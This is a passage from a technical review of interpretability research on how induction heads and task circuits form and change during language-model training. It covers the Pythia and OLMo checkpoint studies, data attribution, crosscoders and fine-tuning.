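Olsson and colleagues had tried something similar in language models by building part of the first stage into the architecture. In their ordinary models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning improved in the same period. The researchers measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models never formed induction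 heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved.

In the modified "smeared key" models, each head $h$ can mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is 0.5, the key at B in "A B … A" is half B's own key and half A's. A query for A can then match the key at B without a previous token head.

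With this change, one-layer models did develop the improvement in in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. Both results fit the explanation that the ordinary circuit takes time to form because its stages have to develop together. They are also stronger evidence of a link between induction and in-context learning than the matching dates, because changing when one appeared also changed when the other did.

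Olsson and colleagues are cautious about larger models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning. They also mention that the abrupt change might happen when a model learns to combine layers in general, which could make several circuits possible at once. The smeared keys count against this explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer and so cannot combine several. Stronger evidence comes from removing the induction heads, which eliminated almost all of the in-context learning in small models without MLP blocks.

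### Why training builds spare heads

The three-weight equations describe one head per layer, but Singh and colleagues' full model had eight heads in its second layer, all of which developed some induction behaviour. The strongest, Head 3, reached 98% accuracy when the researchers disabled the other seven. But disabling Head 3 alone lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads together could make up for its loss. This kind of redundancy can make tests that remove one part at a time misleading.

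Singh and colleagues found this redundancy in a model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as a possible cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Dropout could still be the cause in GPT-2 small, because the extra heads in Singh and colleagues' model were contributing all along, unlike some of the backup heads.

To test whether the model needed so many heads, they retrained it with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight. Each of these models learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model. The additional heads therefore sped up learning, but none was essential. This is probably because heads in the same layer add their outputs together. Each head's gradient pushes it towards the same answer until the combined output is good enough, after which favouring one head over another would barely reduce the loss.

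Head 3 also learned fastest when trained alone, which may be why it became the strongest in the full model. The other heads developed in a different order in the full model than when trained alone. Head 1 was the second to develop in the full model but the third slowest by itself, so Head 3 may have helped it develop.

The first layer had the same redundancy. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better accuracy than chance. The connections between heads in the two layers were many-to-many, which may help explain why researchers can find more than one sufficient set of edges for the same task.

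### Partial circuits that training replaces

An induction circuit can only repeat an answer already in the context, but many prompts require the model to work out a rule from examples and apply it to something new. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such a task and found that accuracy rose in several jumps.

Their data contained three tasks, each of which gave its own labels to the same 64 classes of items. The model read four items with their labels, all from one task, and then had to label a different item. It could memorise the three possible labels for every item, but it had to use the examples to decide which task applied. The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. It went through three phases:

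| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The final item attends to itself | The final item attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The final item attends to the labels | The final item attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its own item | The final item attends to the labels | 100% |

In the first phase, the model does not use the examples and predicts one of the three labels it has memorised for the item, so it should be right about a third of the time. In the last phase, the first layer combines each item with its label, much as a previous token head does, and the second layer uses these pairs to identify the task.

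The middle phase is less obvious, because the model sees which labels are present but not which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain how this can help in a simplified version with two tasks, in which every class has a different label. Suppose one task labels the final item "red" and the other labels it "blue". If "blue" appears in the context beside some other item, the current task has already used that label, so the answer must be "red". With $K$ classes and four examples, the label from the wrong task appears in the context with probability

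$$p = 1 - \binom{K-2}{4} \Big/ \binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1}.$$

If there are nine classes, $p$ is 0.5. The model can identify the label half of the time and otherwise has to guess between two, so its accuracy is 75%. With 64 classes, its accuracy would be 53%. The accuracy of models restricted to this circuit closely matched the theory for several values of $K$. The calculation doesn't explain the 75% accuracy in the main experiment, which had three tasks and let several classes share a label.

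Each plateau in this experiment corresponds to a circuit that already solves part of the problem. In the product calculation, by contrast, the loss barely moves because no combination of weak stages is useful yet. Training also changes existing stages rather than only adding new ones. The first layer attends to the final item in the first phase, attends to the labels in the second, and joins items to their labels in the third. A head that carries out one stage of a finished circuit may therefore have had different roles earlier in training.

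The jumps were hard to see when the model had several heads per layer. Different heads specialised in different circuits at the same time, and overall accuracy rose more smoothly. But individual heads' attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth loss curve in a larger model is weak evidence that its circuits formed gradually.

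## How task circuits appear and change in language models

In small models, researchers can follow every weight from the start of training. For language models, they usually have only checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and must look for a circuit in each one separately. Language models also learn many tasks at once, so a head may help with one prediction before it becomes part of the circuit for another.

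### When abilities and heads appear

The Pythia models suit this work because they were all trained on the same text and each has 154 public checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks: identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparison, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance. They also tested the abilities of models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters but did not search for their circuits.

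Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of text, except that the smallest model never learned to identify indirect objects. Above a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning. On that task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model.

The types of head that support two of these tasks also appeared at similar points in models of every size:

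| Type of head | What it does | Tokens seen when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed | Soon after 2 billion |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11" | About the same time |
| Name mover | Copies the right name to the output | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logits of repeated words that the model already favours | About the same period as name movers |

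The Pythia models learned the greater-than task immediately after induction heads appeared, and they learned to identify indirect objects when name mover heads appeared or just after. Copy suppression heads in Pythia mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, because it occurs more often in the prompt, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right name.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that large models can't learn these tasks faster than small ones because the heads they need don't form any sooner. They connect this to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. Since every Pythia model was trained on the same text, all of them would learn the common skills at about the same point. The study covers only one family of models, so it can't show whether different text would change the timing.

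The match in timing is also too coarse to prove that the heads cause the abilities. After step 512, the checkpoints come at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps, or about 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens, so only about four checkpoints cover the whole period in which name movers appear. The score for each type of head is a sum over the heads in the circuit at that checkpoint, so it can rise just because the search selected more heads. Path patching gives better evidence, since it confirmed that these types of head affect the Pythia models' answers.

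### The heads change but the steps remain

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the model's main successor head, in layer 5, lost that role just as a head in layer 11 took it on. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

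To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. It has much the same steps as in GPT-2 small. They then measured the importance of each step at earlier checkpoints. If $R$ is the group of heads that receives information in a given step, the measure is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the chosen heads through } R}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that feed } R}.$$

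Suppose ablating the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2 through the name movers, and ablating every head before the name movers lowers it by 2.0. The S-inhibition heads' share is then 1.2 out of 2.0, or 60%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed. The shares for the name movers and copy suppression heads, which write the answer, were above 70%. None of the shares changed dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a role.

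This is good evidence that the sequence of steps can persist when the heads that carry it out change. But at each checkpoint, the researchers first selected heads that already behaved like name movers or S-inhibition heads, and then measured how much those heads mattered. If a new mechanism had developed alongside the old one, it would have shown up only as a somewhat lower share for the selected heads. A share of 50% also means that other heads account for half of the effect. The circuits also differ between models, since the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger ones.

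The components in a circuit changed more than its steps did. Circuits in larger models were more stable, and most circuits grew more similar to their final form over time, but the circuit for pronouns changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Some of the changes may come from the search for circuits, because small shifts in the weights can push a borderline component in or out.

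### Circuits become less consistent in a longer run

OLMo-2-1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as Pythia. Li and Subramani examined ten of its checkpoints, eight of them from the main stage of training. The other two each follow a short final stage, in which the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, falls towards zero.

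They measured reuse, the share of each prompt's circuit that recurs across prompts, with a stricter threshold than in their main experiments. A component counted as reused only if it appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of the prompts. Each prompt's circuit has about 27 of OLMo-2-1B's 272 attention heads and MLP blocks. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, reuse was between 44% and 67%, or about 12 to 18 of the 27 components. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% for the indirect-object task and below 20% for every other task.

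The early peak in reuse is hard to interpret because the model was near chance on addition, science questions and colour questions for most of the main stage. The search always selects the top 10% of components, even if the model has no method for the task, and in that case it may select the same general-purpose parts on every prompt. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from checkpoints that perform poorly to be generally meaningless. The later fall in reuse could be an improvement if it means that general parts gave way to parts that depend more on the prompt.

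The indirect-object task gives clearer results, because the model could do it much earlier. Circuits chosen from the top 30% of components had a necessity of 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage. After the final stage, their necessity was only 9% to 13%. Necessity here is the gap between the accuracy without random components and the accuracy without the circuit, as a share of normal accuracy. Invented numbers show two ways in which it can fall from 60% to 12%:

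| Case | Full model | Without random parts | Without the circuit | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| The model needs the circuit less | 100% | 70% | 58% | 12% |
| Any damage now hurts more | 100% | 22% | 10% | 12% |

If the last case applies, the circuit matters as much as before. Li and Subramani warn that this small model is sensitive to random removals. The circuit may also have shrunk, because reuse for this task fell to 7% after the final stage and fewer components may have passed the 95% threshold. Removing fewer components usually does less damage.

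The two studies measured different things, so these results may not conflict with the stable algorithm in Pythia. Li and Subramani tested whether the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and how often the full model still answers correctly without them. Tigges and colleagues chose heads by what they do and measured their average effect on the logit difference. If a model spread name moving over more heads, with different heads active for different names, fewer components would recur across prompts, but the share of the effect that goes through name movers would stay high.

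The longer training run can't explain the whole difference, because much of the fall in reuse came within the first 400 billion tokens. The low necessity after the final stage is a more serious challenge, since the Pythia models have no comparable stage. Researchers could test whether the algorithm survives that stage by using path patching on OLMo-2-1B just before and after it. Until then, there is no good reason to assume the algorithm survives every kind of further training.

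### Which stage comes first

In the small-model proof, the output stage of the induction circuit forms first, then matching, and attention to the previous token comes last. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, found a different order in language models. Their test prompts contain two pairs of tokens, each with a key and a value a fixed distance apart, followed by a query that repeats one of the keys. They gave every head three scores:

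- **Binding** is the attention from each value back to its own key, minus the average attention at other distances.
- **Matching** is the attention from the query to the right value, minus its attention to the wrong one.
- **Transport** is how much more the head would favour the right answer over the wrong one if it copied the right value instead of the wrong one.

Binding became usable before matching. Early in training, binding worked in both an ordinary run and one with reordered data, while matching had hardly begun in the ordinary run. None of the heads that scored highest early on were among the highest-scoring heads at the end, so heads exchange roles here too.

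Binding comes before matching in the language models but after it in the proof. The comparison is not exact, because the proof dates each stage by when a weight passes a threshold, while the language-model scores measure how selective a head's behaviour is. The evidence is also clearer for binding and matching than for when the output stage forms.

One explanation is that attending to the previous token helps predict ordinary text before any induction circuit exists. After "used to", the next word is probably a verb, but after "went to" it is more likely to be "the" or a place. A head that brings information about "used" or "went" to the position of "to" therefore lowers the loss straight away. In the task for the proof, the items and labels are random, so this attention is useful only for induction. The same is true of the text-like data that Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues used, where the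 next character normally depends only on the current one.

This explanation depends on which predictions train a given stage. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the gradient for a feature at one position into three parts:

| Part | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct | The next-token prediction at the same position |
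| Pre-cached | Predictions at later positions, which read the feature through attention |
| Shared | Predictions that don't use this feature here but train the same weights, because every position uses the same weights |

They tested the pre-cached part with a task much like induction. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. A two-layer model can solve this by marking each token that comes after an "A" in the first layer and attending to the marked tokens in the second. In the random half, these marks don't improve any immediate prediction. When they blocked the gradients that flow through attention to earlier positions, so that no position could learn to prepare information for a later one, the models could no longer learn the task. A first stage that doesn't help with the immediate prediction therefore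 depends on training signals from the later positions that use it.

Simple grammar did not have this problem. In tiny models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the residual stream about equally well whether or not they blocked the gradients. The gradients still mattered for other things, since blocking them raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 8% to 4%.

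They also measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature during training. If $w$ is the feature's direction, $r_\theta$ the residual stream at the current point in training and $r_{\theta^*}$ the stream in the finished model, the distance still to go is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot r_\theta - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\big)^2 .$$

They repeated each training run with the same starting weights and data, and calculated how much each part of every weight update reduced $R$. One of their models predicted legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the direct contribution could not be distinguished from zero, but the pre-cached and shared contributions were both positive. The model still represented these squares, though less well than the others.

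These experiments support both halves of the explanation, that features which help predict the next token can form without a later stage, while features with no immediate use can't form until signals arrive from elsewhere. But Rofin and colleagues did not track attention to the previous token in a language model, or record when each stage of a circuit formed. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues establish why binding comes first. A direct test would divide the gradient of a previous-token head in the same way and check whether the direct part builds the head before matching begins.

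Retraining a large model usually takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation on Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code and other formal text. Because the approximation describes only the finished model, it can't show what caused a feature to form early in training.

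### Choosing data that speeds up a circuit

If a circuit needs particular examples to form, training on those examples earlier should make it form sooner. Jianhui Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) developed mechanistic data attribution, which traces a part of a model, such as an induction head, back to the training examples that shaped it. They report using it to make induction heads form sooner in Pythia models of several sizes.

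Chen and colleagues used these scores to rank examples by their influence on the query and key matrices that carry out matching. They trained one model on examples chosen with a checkpoint from the period when matching was forming, and another on examples chosen with a checkpoint from the end of training. After 1.2 billion tokens, the first model had a loss of 3.796 and the second 3.822, so the first model's perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) was 2.6% lower. The examples that help build a circuit seem to differ somewhat from those that influence it once it works, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

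The order of the examples had a smaller effect. Three models with 160 million parameters were trained on the same selected examples in different orders. Overall perplexity was 7.669 when examples that exercised binding and matching together came before those chosen for matching alone, 7.687 when the two kinds were mixed, and 7.702 in the reverse order. On web text, the reverse order was slightly better than the other two.

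The main experiment compared two models with about 1.5 billion parameters over 100 billion tokens of training. They started from the same weights and were trained on the same examples, but one was trained first on 1.2 billion tokens of selected examples and then continued with ordinary sampling.

| Tokens | Perplexity, ordinary order | Perplexity, selected examples first |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 |
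| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

By 82 billion tokens, the model with the selected examples had passed the other model's final score. The final perplexities differ by only 0.4%, but this small lead corresponds to a saving of 18 billion tokens because both models were improving very slowly by then.

The researchers did only one run of each kind at this length. In three independent comparisons at 3 billion tokens, the selected examples lowered perplexity by 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%, so the direction of the effect seems reliable. It is less clear that the gain comes from the induction circuit. Predictions after a repeated token that had earlier been followed by several different tokens should depend heavily on such a circuit, but they improved in only two of the three comparisons.

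Chen and colleagues cite a related caution from Sabry and Belz (2026), who distinguish signs of induction heads from actual gains in in-context learning. A stronger test would disable the circuit in both 100-billion-token models and check whether the difference between them disappears.

### Following features across checkpoints

Heads are easy to compare between checkpoints because each one stays in the same place. Learned features are harder, because a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would give separate lists of features with no link between them. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints. With $x_c$ for the activations at checkpoint $c$, it calculates

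$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}} f + b^c_{\text{dec}} .$$

The feature activations $f$ are common to all the checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder matrices.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of three models of about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. To study subject-verb agreement, they used gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint. They divided the size of each effect by the total across checkpoints to get each checkpoint's share. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

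In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, and then stayed level. The features behind it kept changing:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
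| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, features for grammatical groups mostly replaced features for particular fragments. The fragment "man" was an exception, mattering early and late but hardly at all in between. In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, and some later ones covered several. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most important features than before. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

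A change in these shares doesn't always mean that the model has learned something new. The crosscoders read only one layer, so a feature that seems to appear late may already have existed in another layer. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that labelling features is partly subjective and that gradient estimates don't guarantee a causal effect. A list of features also doesn't include the edges between them, so it can't show whether the new features joined the old pathway or a different one.

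### What fine-tuning does to a circuit

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. It could strengthen a circuit the model already has or connect existing components in new ways. Prakash and colleagues (2024) examined models with 7 billion parameters and concluded that fine-tuning strengthened existing circuits. Circuit studies from 2025 put more emphasis on changes to the edges, which are the connections between components. Both can be true, because a fine-tuned model can keep the same heads while changing what information passes between them.

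The final training stage of OLMo-2-1B resembles fine-tuning in that it uses selected text, probably including material similar to the test tasks. During this stage, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%. Reuse rose to between 30% and 33% on this task but fell on indirect objects, so the same stage can make one circuit more consistent and another less so.

Removing the larger version of the colour circuit lowered accuracy from at least 93% to between 28% and 30%, while removing random components lowered it to between 38% and 63%. Removing the smaller version did no more damage than removing random components. The model was poor at the colour questions before the final stage, so that stage may have had little to strengthen.

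Chen and colleagues experimented on a model that already had the relevant knowledge. They took the model trained on 100 billion tokens in the ordinary order and chose 512 facts for which it preferred the right answer to a wrong one when asked directly, but preferred it less strongly when background text without the answer came before the question. They then trained the model on another 25 million tokens. One version of this training text restated the facts, another contained practice at answering after background text, and a third contained both. A fourth, the control, contained practice with other facts.

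| Additional training | Right answer preferred after background text |
|---|---|
| Other facts | 82.0% |
| Restating the facts | 84.0% |
| Answering after background text | 93.4% |
| Both | 95.3% |

The test used the same facts as training but a new form of prompt. Practice at using the facts raised accuracy by 11 percentage points over the control, while restating them raised it by only 2. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing route from a stored fact to the output. But the researchers measured only the answers, and new edges between the same components could have produced the same improvement. They would have to trace the edges for these facts before and after the additional training to distinguish the two explanations.
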